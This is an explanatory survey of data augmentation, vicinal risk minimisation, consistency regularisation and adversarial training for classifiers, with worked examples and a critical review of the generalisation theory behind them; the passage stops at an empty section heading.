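# Training on a neighbourhood around each example: augmentation, style transfer and adversarial perturbation as routes to better generalisation

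## Background: from training points to training regions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as scanned digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its outputs on a set of labelled examples match the labels. Standard training scores the model only on these examples. An alternative treats each example as representing a neighbourhood, a region of similar inputs with the same label. The trainer makes altered copies of the example and trains the model on those as well. The copies can be made by, for example, shifting or recolouring the original, repainting it in another style, generating variants with a second model, or searching for a small change that makes the classifier err.

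Data augmentation, the simplest version of this idea, is old and nearly universal. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) describes it as a standard ingredient of machine learning, but also reports that it can have competing effects on performance. The copies add no new labels, but they can help because ordinary training doesn't specify how the model should behave around each example.

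### Loss, generalisation and overfitting

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. When the target is a number, a common choice is the squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer and $f(x)$ the model's output. When the target is a class, the natural loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but this function has no useful slope. Trainers usually replace it with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. The training algorithm computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

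The goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on new inputs from the same source, and a low loss on the training examples is only a means to it. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gave the classical account of how models fail to generalise. A model that is too limited misses structure in the data, while one that is too complex fits the noise in it, which is called overfitting. Both do badly on new data. For example, a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through ten points scattered about a straight line while swinging wildly between them.

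Large neural networks complicate this picture because they can fit even randomly mislabelled examples perfectly and still predict reasonably well, which is called benign overfitting. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is not unique to neural networks. He reproduces it with a 150th-order polynomial whose training penalty grows with the order of each term. This model can fit pure noise exactly but still learns a sensible curve from structured data. On his account, a flexible model is safe to use if something biases it towards simple solutions among the many that fit. Training on neighbourhoods can provide a fairly specific bias of this kind, because the trainer chooses what the function should do near each example.

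### Empirical risk minimisation

The quantity a trainer would like to minimise is the expected loss over the true distribution $P$ of inputs and labels,

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x,y).$$

Nobody knows $P$. The usual substitute is the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and choosing the model that makes this average smallest is empirical risk minimisation. It amounts to replacing $P$ with a distribution that puts a lump of probability $1/n$ exactly on each training example and none anywhere else. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, list this among the reasons the method can go wrong when data are scarce: the substitute gives zero mass to every part of the input space that the sample happened to miss. Two functions that agree on the training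 points therefore have the same empirical risk, however differently they behave a hair's breadth away. Something else has to choose between them, such as the form of the model, the optimiser or an explicit penalty.

### Deformed digits and tangent propagation

Practitioners trained on variations of their examples well before anyone had a general formula for doing so. By 1990, researchers in character recognition were enlarging their training sets with translated and rotated copies of the images. In the early 1990s, Simard, Victorri and colleagues called this the distortion model in *Tangent Prop* and listed two drawbacks. The user has to choose the size of the distortions and the number of copies. More seriously, a slightly rotated 3 is almost identical to the original, so each copy adds little information and training becomes slow.

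Their alternative, tangent propagation, does not use the copies. Rotating an image by a tiny angle, subtracting the original pixel by pixel and dividing by the angle gives a tangent vector, the direction in input space in which the image starts to move as it rotates. If a classifier ignores small rotations, its output should have zero slope in that direction. The method therefore minimises $E + \mu E_r$, where $E$ is the ordinary loss, $E_r$ is a penalty that sums the squared slopes along the chosen tangent vectors over the training set, and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. Small transformations combine linearly, so a network with zero slope under horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero slope under any small diagonal one.

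Simard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a toy problem, a one-dimensional function with three flat stretches. Tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 sweeps through the training set, and the distortion model after 8,000. Each sweep also took somewhat less computation, making tangent propagation about ten times faster overall. However, a slope describes the function only very close to the example, so penalising it does not directly constrain the function's output for a digit rotated by thirty degrees.

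### Vicinal risk minimisation

The general formula came in 2000. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, had briefly introduced the principle of vicinal risk minimisation in a book, and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, worked it out with him. They replace the lump of probability at each training point $x_i$ with a distribution $P_{x_i}$ spread over its vicinity, and minimise

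$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

The label inside the integral is still $y_i$, so every point in the neighbourhood gets the label of the example at its centre. A simple choice for $P_{x_i}$ is a Gaussian centred on $x_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma = 0$, the Gaussian shrinks to $x_i$ itself and the formula becomes empirical risk minimisation again.

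Chapelle and colleagues say that success depends on the quality of the estimated distribution and the size of the set of functions the trainer searches, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. If the search covers every possible function, empirical risk minimisation does not determine predictions away from the training data. Vicinal risk minimisation with Gaussian clouds still does, and it produces the Parzen window classifier, which labels a new input by a vote of the training points weighted by closeness. The paper offered no full theory, but *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) later derived bounds in which the chance of beating empirical risk minimisation rises as the vicinal distribution approximates the true one more closely.

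Several established methods turned out to be special cases of training on regions. With a linear model and squared loss, placing a Gaussian cloud around each training point gives ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Stretching each cloud along the directions in which the label does not change gives augmentation with deformed copies and, for infinitesimal deformations, tangent propagation. With a linear classifier, smoothing the data with a Gaussian is equivalent to smoothing the loss. This turns the loss's hard step between right and wrong into an S-curve and produces a logistic classifier with a constraint on its weights.

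If a straight boundary can separate the classes, then as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the vicinal risk, and the best boundary approaches that of the support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. At exactly $\sigma = 0$, every boundary that separates the examples is equally good, so even a vanishingly small neighbourhood provides a basis for choosing between them.

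Chapelle and colleagues ran small tests and called the results preliminary. They trained linear classifiers on 10 to 80 examples from a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case, and averaged the test error over 100 runs. They tried both a single cloud width for all examples and an adaptive width that was larger where the data were sparse.

| Test error of each classifier | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples | 80 examples |
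|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin SVM | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Soft-margin SVM | 11.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Vicinal, one width | 10.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Vicinal, adaptive width | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The advantage of adaptive widths over the soft-margin machine (the version that tolerates some misclassified examples) falls from 1.5 percentage points at 10 examples to 0.3 at 80, as one would expect if neighbourhoods stand in for missing data. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the task was to distinguish ones from all other digits. The error fell from 3.34% to 2.54% with 500 training images and from 2.94% to 1.96% with 2,000. These larger gains are weaker evidence because the only comparison was with the hard-margin machine, the weakest method in the breast cancer test.

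A last experiment added unlabelled points, training the model to give the same answer throughout each point's vicinity as at the point itself. On two overlapping bell curves centred at −1.6 and 1.6, the reported error fell from 6.5% to 4.3%. The idea lasted, but the result can't be right as printed, because the best possible rule for those curves, a threshold at zero, errs about 5.5% of the time.

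### Three training objectives

Most methods in this field minimise one of three quantities, or a mixture of them. Below, $\delta$ is a change to an input.

The **average-case objective** is vicinal risk with the change drawn at random from some distribution $r$:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\ell(f(x_i+\delta), y_i)\big].$$

In practice, the trainer rarely computes the expectation. The program draws a fresh random copy each time it uses an example, and averaging over many passes approximates the expectation. Ordinary augmentation works this way, and so does mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels.

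The **worst-case objective** uses the most damaging member of the neighbourhood:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x_i+\delta), y_i).$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the change, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong, found by an approximate search for the maximum loss within this budget. Adversarial training means training on such inputs.

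For the same set of changes, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss, and often much higher. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that the worst-case objective ignores how rare the damaging change is, so a tiny part of the neighbourhood can determine the outcome. They propose excluding a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the changes, those with the highest loss, and guarding against the rest. A small $\rho$ keeps the objective close to the worst case, while larger values move it towards the average.

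The **consistency loss** compares the model with itself. Take two members $x_i'$ and $x_i''$ of one neighbourhood and minimise

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\ell(f(x_i'), y_i) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x_i'), f(x_i'')\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Versions differ in detail. *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) feeds two random copies of each input through the same network and penalises the difference between the resulting class probabilities. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared several choices of $D$ between an original and its altered copy and favoured the squared difference between the raw scores. Because $D$ makes no use of the label, it works on unlabelled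 inputs too, and *Cross-View Consistency Regularisation for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) puts it at the core of recent successes in learning from partly labelled data.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, showed that a consistency term can lower error even when every example has a label. Their result is for linear regression with label-preserving changes, which leave the true distribution of labels unchanged. Suppose the data have $d$ dimensions, the copies vary in $d_{\text{aug}}$ of them, and the $N$ labels carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Strict consistency gives an expected excess error of $(d - d_{\text{aug}})\sigma^2/N$, while simply adding the copies to the training set gives $(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\sigma^2/N$, with $d'$ between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. For 30 dimensions, 20 of them varied, 50 examples and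 unit noise, the error is 0.2 with strict consistency and between 0.2 and 0.6 with added copies. Strict consistency prevents the model from depending on the 20 varied directions, which leaves 10 to estimate, whereas training on copies only discourages that dependence.

The effect also appeared in a real network, but it was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding augmented copies to the training set gave 69.40% test accuracy, and the consistency loss gave 70.56% at its best weight. When they applied ten random transformations in a row to each image, adding copies did better, with 69.66% against 68.95% for the consistency loss. They attributed this to images so altered that their labels no longer held, because the consistency loss still pushes the network to give matching outputs for the original and altered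 images when those outputs should differ.

### A linear example

A model with two inputs and output $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows how the average and the worst case differ. Add Gaussian noise $\delta$ with variance $s^2$ in each coordinate and write $r = y - w\cdot x$ for the model's error on the clean input. The squared loss on the noisy copy is

$$(r - w\cdot\delta)^2 = r^2 - 2r\,(w\cdot\delta) + (w\cdot\delta)^2.$$

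The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term averages to $s^2\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. The average-case objective is therefore the ordinary loss plus $s^2\|w\|^2$, which is ridge regression. For $w = (3,4)$ the squared length is $9 + 16 = 25$, and with $s = 0.1$ the penalty is $0.01 \times 25 = 0.25$. The penalty is the same for every example, however well the model fits it.

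Under a worst-case perturbation, the added loss depends on the model's error. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives the exact solution for linear models, which is $(|r| + \epsilon\|w\|)^2$ for one example and a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the same $w$, this is $(|r| + 0.5)^2 = r^2 + |r| + 0.25$. An example that the model fits perfectly has a loss of 0.25, the same as under random noise. An example with an error of 1 has a worst-case loss of 2.25, compared with an average loss of 1.25 under random noise.

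Despite the agreement at $r = 0$, the noise and the attack can change the input by very different amounts. In two dimensions their lengths are similar. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and noise with $s = 0.1$ in each has a typical length of about 5.5. Only the part of the noise along $w$ affects the output, and that part is still about 0.1. An attack entirely along $w$ does the same damage with a change fifty-five times shorter.

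Now suppose the model classifies by the sign of its score, and let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The raw score margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the answer is right. For a positive example, the most damaging Euclidean step of length 0.1 points in the opposite direction to $w$. This step is $(-0.06, -0.08)$, and it lowers the score by $3 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 0.08 = 0.5$, which is 0.1 times the length of $w$. It leaves an example with margin 2 correctly classified but flips one with margin 0.4, which Gaussian noise with $s = 0.1$ would flip only about one time in five. The damage also depends on the norm used to limit the step. If each coordinate may change by 0.1 independently, the margin can fall by $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$, because the relevant length of $w$ is then the sum of its absolute entries, as *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*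 (2024) sets out.

Bishop's 1995 result extends the average case to nonlinear networks. For small noise and squared loss, training on noisy inputs is equivalent to training on clean ones with a penalty proportional to the noise variance times the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input coordinate. For $w\cdot x$ those slopes are 3 and 4, and the sum of their squares is again 25. The derivation assumes plentiful data and a network flexible enough to approximate the best possible function. It also drops all higher-order terms, so it doesn't cover large distortions such as a rotation or a change of style.

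### Measuring accuracy, and what a network covers

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues use a broader form of robust accuracy, in which the attacker picks the most damaging transformation from a fixed list. Their ordinary MNIST network scored 99.2% on upright digits, but 28.9% when a digit counted as correct only if the network also recognised it at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees of rotation.

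Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on, such as photographs from another camera or patients from another hospital. It can occur without an adversary searching for inputs the model gets wrong. A model can be robust to a small worst-case change in every pixel and still do badly on foggy images, because fog changes the pixels by much more than that.

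These measures are computed on the trained model, whereas the trainer prescribes a neighbourhood as part of the training procedure. The trained model may or may not assign the right label throughout that neighbourhood. The covered region is the set of inputs around a training point to which the trained model does assign that point's correct label. In the linear example, the point with margin 0.4 lies $0.4/5 = 0.08$ from the boundary, so a prescribed ball of radius 0.1 extends beyond the covered region. In the opposite direction, the covered region is unbounded and includes inputs outside the prescribed ball, some of which may belong to the other class.

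For a network, the region has no such simple shape. *Neural Expansion* (2026) probes it by moving from a training point along straight lines until the predicted class changes, and calls the set of points reached this way ray coverage. A network can also label every point in a neighbourhood correctly without treating the points alike. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and their colour-reversed negatives. It classified 95.4% of test digits correctly under every one of their contrast changes, but scored only 37.5 out of 100 on their invariance test, which checks whether the copies of a digit are each other's nearest neighbours in the network's output.

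## What has been proved about covering input space

The theorems that favour training on neighbourhoods mostly rest on the idea that if a model's loss barely changes between a training example and the inputs around it, its results on the training set are a good guide to its results on new inputs nearby. The proof then depends on how many neighbourhoods are needed to cover most new inputs. The theorems on the other side rely on a similar count for balls in a high-dimensional space, where the number is impractically large.

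### Counting cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, turned the idea into a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the training set. Suppose the space of labelled examples splits into $K$ separate cells, and whenever a training example and a new example share a cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most $\epsilon(S)$, where $S$ is the training set. A training algorithm that achieves this for every possible training set is $(K, \epsilon)$-robust. (This $\epsilon$ is a difference in loss and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of $n$ examples,

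$$\text{gap} \le \epsilon(S) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The $\epsilon(S)$ term accounts for differences within a cell. The square-root term accounts for the possibility that, by chance, too many training examples fall in one cell and too few in another. It depends only on how far the fractions of $n$ random draws that land in each of $K$ cells can stray from the cells' true probabilities.

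With 50,000 training examples, a loss of at most 1 and 95% confidence, the numerator for $K = 1{,}000$ cells is about $1{,}386 + 6$, and the square root is 0.17. For $K = 100$ the square root is 0.05. If the loss counts mistakes, the error rate on new data then exceeds the training error by at most $\epsilon(S)$ plus 17 percentage points with 1,000 cells, or $\epsilon(S)$ plus 5 points with 100. Beyond about 36,000 cells the square root exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

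That is a small number of cells for a large space. Splitting each of 16 coordinates in two makes 65,536 cells, and even a small colour image has 3,072 coordinates. The bound is therefore useful only if the cells follow the way the data vary, so that one cell holds, say, a truck along with its shifted and recoloured versions. Training on neighbourhoods pushes the model towards the same loss on all of those versions, so the cells can be larger and fewer.

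A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. A classifier that predicts the same class for every input has a constant loss within each true class. With ten equally common classes, it satisfies the condition with $K = 10$ and $\epsilon(S) = 0$, so its gap is at most 0.02 even though it is wrong 90% of the time.

The condition is also stricter than good generalisation requires. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) reports that Xu and Mannor proved a weaker version necessary and sufficient for the generalisation gap to vanish as the data grow. The full version is only sufficient, and *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that an algorithm that fails the condition may still produce a model that generalises well. Later work has tightened the sampling term without changing the role of $\epsilon(S)$. According to *Robustness Implies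 Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), researchers have applied the original bound to support vector machines, deep networks, face recognition and much else, partly because its dependence on $\epsilon(S)$ is intuitive.

### Covering a dataset with transformations

Trainers cannot tell from Xu and Mannor's bound which transformations will produce large cells. Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, proposed a number that one can compute from the dataset before training. They define an example's orbit as the set of all versions of it that the allowed transformations can produce. The distance between two examples is the length of the shortest route from one to the other, where moving along any training example's orbit adds no length. A sample cover at resolution $\epsilon$ is a subset of the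 dataset such that every example is within distance $\epsilon$ of some member of the subset. The sample covering number $N$ is the size of the smallest sample cover.

The theory concerns models that are invariant, meaning that their output stays the same under every allowed transformation. Such a model's behaviour on the cover largely fixes its behaviour on the whole dataset. At resolution zero, for models with outputs between $-B$ and $B$, Zhu and colleagues prove that

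$$\text{Rademacher complexity} \le 24B\sqrt{N/n}.$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the generalisation gap. The complexity of such models can't exceed $B$, so the constant 24 means the inequality helps only when $N$ is below $n/576$. With 50,000 images, the transformations would have to regenerate the whole set exactly from at most 86 of them. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, contains no two images that are rotated copies of each other, so $N$ equals $n$ under rotation.

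To get around this, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the model's output changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. Examples near each other's orbits then get similar outputs, so a cover at a resolution above zero becomes useful, though it adds an error term that grows with $\kappa\epsilon$.

Their estimate takes three steps. First, for every pair of images, the program finds the smallest distance between any transformed version of one and any transformed version of the other, sampling transformations where there are infinitely many. It then runs a shortest-path algorithm over all the images, because the shortest route between two may pass through transformed versions of others. Finally, a clustering method looks for a small set of images that covers the rest. Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable in general, but the approximations can only raise the estimate. The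 shortest-path step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images, so the team worked with random samples of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 800 rendered views of 3D objects from ShapeNet.

Cropping gave the smallest covering number on CIFAR-10, and changing the viewpoint gave the smallest on ShapeNet by a wide margin. Zhu and colleagues then trained a ResNet18 with each transformation as augmentation.

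| Test accuracy with each transformation | CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | CIFAR-10, all images | ShapeNet, 100 images per class | ShapeNet, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.05% | 85.43% | 67.75% | 91.81% |
| Flipping | 44.19% | 89.67% | 69.75% | 92.07% |
| Rotation | 47.02% | 89.91% | 70.25% | 91.85% |
| Cropping | 50.47% | 92.52% | 74.88% | 92.64% |
| Change of viewpoint | not tested | not tested | 78.13% | 94.38% |

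The transformation with the smallest covering number had the highest accuracy in each column. This is decent evidence that the covering number can be used to identify the best transformation, but it comes from ranking three transformations on one dataset and four on the other, and the accuracy differences between flipping and rotation are often small.

Like Xu and Mannor's bound, the covering number concerns only the gap between training and test performance. Zhu and colleagues showed on ShapeNet that a smaller gap does not guarantee higher test accuracy. They added a consistency penalty between an image and its other views and raised its weight from 0 to 100. The accuracy gap fell steadily from 8.19 points to 1.03. Test accuracy rose from 91.81% to a peak of 94.68% at a weight of 1, then fell back to 91.85% because the heavily penalised network could no longer fit its training data.

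The method also can't detect a transformation that destroys the label. Suppose the allowed transformations include fading an image gradually to black. Every orbit then meets at the black image, so every distance is zero and a single example covers the dataset. But a model invariant to fading must give every image the same label. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask users to check from domain knowledge that the transformations preserve labels.

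### Averaging and variance

Another argument concerns the randomness of the training sample. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, credit Chen, Dobriban and Lee with a general framework in which averaging over a group of transformations lowers both Rademacher complexity and variance. A group is a set of transformations, such as rotations, that one can combine and undo.

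The core of the argument is short. Let $f(x)$ be any quantity that training computes from an example, such as its loss, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of $f(gx)$ over all transformations $g$. If the data distribution is invariant, so that a transformed example $gx$ is as likely as $x$ itself, then $f$ and $\bar f$ have the same mean, and

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \operatorname{Var} \bar f(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gx)\big].$$

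The last term can't be negative, so averaging never increases the variance, and it reduces the variance whenever $f$ differs between versions of the same example. Suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric about zero, and the transformation flips the sign of $x$. Averaging $f(x) = x + x^2$ over both signs gives $x^2$. Both functions have mean 1, but the variance falls from 3 to 2. An estimate of the mean from $n$ examples therefore has variance $2/n$ instead of $3/n$.

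Suppose the bell curve is centred on 1 instead, but the trainer still treats the sign as irrelevant. Averaging still reduces the variance from 11 to 6, but it also shifts the mean from its true value of 3 to 2. With $n$ examples, the expected squared error is $11/n$ without averaging and $6/n + 1$ with it, so averaging gives a lower error with fewer than five examples and a higher one with more than five. Assuming a wrong symmetry can therefore help when data are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful.

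Real augmentations are rarely exact symmetries. Bouyahia and colleagues mention that a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* calls the requirement that the data be at least approximately invariant a very strong assumption, and several theories now drop it.

### Theories without exact symmetry

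*Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* covers general vicinities, including Gaussian clouds and the blended examples of mixup. It splits the difference between a model's true risk and its vicinal risk into a smoothing error and a sampling error. The smoothing error is the difference between the loss at an input and the average loss over the input's vicinity. The sampling error is the usual one for $n$ examples, but for the smoothed loss. The paper proves that smoothing adds little complexity if the functions can't change too steeply. This supports the view of Chapelle and colleagues that good vicinities and a small set of functions can each make up for the lack of the other.

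Its proof requires each training example to have a fresh example close by. The theorem for this step shows that the probability of any matched pair being more than $\xi$ apart is at most $c\,e^{-n\xi^2/2D}$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $c$ is a fixed constant. The distance compares the two examples' ranks within the data on each coordinate.

This rate can't be right in many dimensions. If points are drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the paper's distance is close to Euclidean distance. A ball of radius 0.5 fills at most 0.25% of the cube, so there is at least an 8% chance that none of 1,000 fresh points lands within 0.5 of a given training point. The formula gives $c$ times 0.000004. With 2,000 points the chance is at least 0.7% and the formula gives $c$ times $10^{-11}$, so no fixed $c$ can correct the formula. The split into smoothing cost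 and sampling error doesn't depend on this theorem and still supports the qualitative conclusion, but the paper's rates deserve little weight for images.

Bouyahia and colleagues use information theory to bound the gap between the loss on original data and the training loss on augmented copies. The bound is the sum of three quantities, multiplied by a constant that reflects how widely the loss varies. Distribution shift measures how far the augmented data depart from the original data. Memorisation is the amount of information the trained parameters carry about individual training examples. Augmentation sensitivity is the amount of information they carry about which random transformations were drawn during training.

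They tie these to the group diameter, the largest average distance by which a random transformation moves any input:

$$\Delta_G = \sup_z \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[d(z, Gz)\big].$$

Under smoothness assumptions, distribution shift and augmentation sensitivity both have upper bounds that grow with the diameter $\Delta_G$. Averaging over transformations provably can't increase memorisation when the data distribution is invariant. There is also an argument that a larger diameter should reduce memorisation further, but it gives no explicit formula. The resulting advice is to choose a moderate diameter, since small transformations barely regularise and large ones distort the data.

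The bound's tightness depends heavily on the dimension. Bouyahia and colleagues work out the case of estimating the mean of Gaussian data with Gaussian noise as the augmentation. For 3,072 coordinates, their formula gives a distribution-shift term of about 0.19 times the largest possible loss when the noise has 1% of the data's variance, and 1.8 times when it has 10%. At 10%, the bound guarantees nothing because this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss.

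They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) with rotations and shifts of increasing strength, and estimated each quantity with auxiliary neural networks. The bound tracked the measured gap. But distribution shift dominated the bound, while the two information terms stayed roughly level and the total rose steadily with the strength of the augmentation. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the theory's account of the harm from strong augmentation than to its account of the benefit from mild augmentation.

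The random-feature analysis gives a better estimate of the benefit than the other theories because it approximates the test error, while they only bound it from above. In this model only the last layer of the network learns, and the earlier layers keep random or frozen weights. The analysis allows for features that don't suit the task and augmentation that changes the data distribution. Its formula is accurate when there are many examples, a similar number of features and a ridge penalty that isn't too small.

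In the simplest case, where the features are right and the augmented copies of each example average to the original, augmentation acts as an extra ridge penalty that is strongest in the directions along which the copies vary most. This helps if those directions carry little information about the answer and hurts if they carry a lot.

Simulations in 1,000 dimensions used deliberately mismatched features and an augmentation that replaced random coordinates with noise. Augmentation reduced the error mainly by reducing variance. The bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over training sets, stayed about the same until the augmentation became unrealistically strong. According to the paper, this is because the mismatched features already cause a large bias, and augmentation adds a negligible amount by comparison. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, where the model had to fill in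 a missing 5-by-5 patch at the centre of each digit. When data were scarce, noise, random masking and a mixture of the two all beat plain ridge regression, mostly by reducing variance. Whether this carries over to networks that learn their own features is an open question.

### Balls and the tube around the data

These results all concern average loss on new data. Robustness to an attacker requires correct answers on every input within the perturbation budget, and the geometry makes this much harder. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes that natural inputs lie on a data manifold, a surface of low dimension $k$ in an input space of high dimension $d$. An attacker can start from any point on the surface and move up to $\epsilon$ in any direction, so a robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the surface.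 Standard adversarial training searches only the balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the training examples.

A flat two-dimensional surface shows how little of the tube those balls can fill. If the training examples lie on a square grid with spacing $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, the points of the surface furthest from any example are the centres of the grid squares, exactly $\delta$ away. Balls of radius $\delta$ then just cover the surface, and each example accounts for an area of $2\delta^2$.

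Next, consider the points of the tube at distance $h$ from the surface in one perpendicular direction. Each ball meets this layer in a disc with area $\pi(\delta^2 - h^2)$. On the surface itself, the disc's area is $\pi\delta^2$, more than enough. At $h = \delta$ the disc has shrunk to a point. In high dimensions nearly all the tube's volume lies close to $h = \delta$, for the same reason that most of a large ball's volume lies near its skin. With $d - 2$ perpendicular directions, the average of $h^2$ over the tube is $\delta^2(d-2)/d$, so the average disc has area

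$$\pi\left(\delta^2 - \delta^2\,\frac{d-2}{d}\right) = \frac{2\pi\delta^2}{d}.$$

Dividing by $2\delta^2$ gives $\pi/d$, which is an upper limit on the fraction of the tube that the balls fill, because it counts overlaps more than once. The radius and the size of the surface cancel out. The balls fill at most about 3% of the tube at $d = 100$ and about 0.1% at $d = 3{,}072$. Filling the tube at $d = 3{,}072$ would therefore take at least 978 times as many examples as covering the surface.

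Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version for a curved $k$-dimensional surface and any finite training set, as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough that the tube doesn't overlap itself. The share of the tube that the balls cover shrinks in proportion to $(2\pi/(d-k))^{k/2}$ as the codimension $d-k$, the number of directions that lead off the surface, increases. In the grid example the balls cover the whole surface, so a model that is right within them classifies every natural input correctly. The result applies to robust accuracy but not to clean accuracy.

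### Nearest neighbours need fewer examples

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared this idealised form of adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. They placed two flat $k$-dimensional surfaces, one per class, a distance of 2 apart. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a point on either surface to its nearest example, and consider an input that has moved $\epsilon$ off its surface towards the other class. The nearest example of the right class is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \delta^2}$ away.

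The ball-trained model is sure to be right only if this distance is at most 1, the radius at which balls from the two classes touch. That requires $\delta \le \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right as long as no example of the other class is closer, and the other surface is $2-\epsilon$ away, so it needs only $\delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$. The number of examples needed to reach a given $\delta$ grows as $1/\delta^k$, which makes the ratio between the two training sets

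$$2^k\left(\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}\right)^{k/2} \ge 2^{k/2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the ball-trained model needs 2.7 times as many examples when $k = 2$ and about 135 times as many when $k = 10$. Converting covering distances to exact counts leaves out constants, and the 2019 sequel states the gap more cautiously, as an order of growth.

To test the theory, the pair trained networks on two such planes, with 450 examples arranged on grids and with balls of radius 1. Adversarial examples were still easy to find with perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbation needed shrank as the number of dimensions grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored perfectly. Increasing the training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 examples improved the network, but it still did worse than nearest neighbours with 450.

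The test points were a hard case for the balls because they all lay at the centres of the grid squares, exactly 1 away from the nearest examples, so any step off the plane took the input out of every ball. On the same grid, the formula guarantees that nearest neighbours is robust up to a budget of 0.75.

Another experiment measured the direction of attacks on ordinary networks trained on two concentric circles. Between 88% and 97% of the perturbations, depending on the codimension, pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data, which fits the explanation that adversarial examples are errors just off the data surface.

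The evidence from MNIST is less clear. An attack on an adversarially trained network, with a budget of 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours still classified 78% of the same images correctly. But those images were designed to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled them but not the network. Some of these images had started to look like a different digit. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, most people would read one of them as an 8, but the network classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence. A large perturbation can change the true label, and a classifier that keeps its old answer is then wrong.

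### Voronoi cells instead of balls

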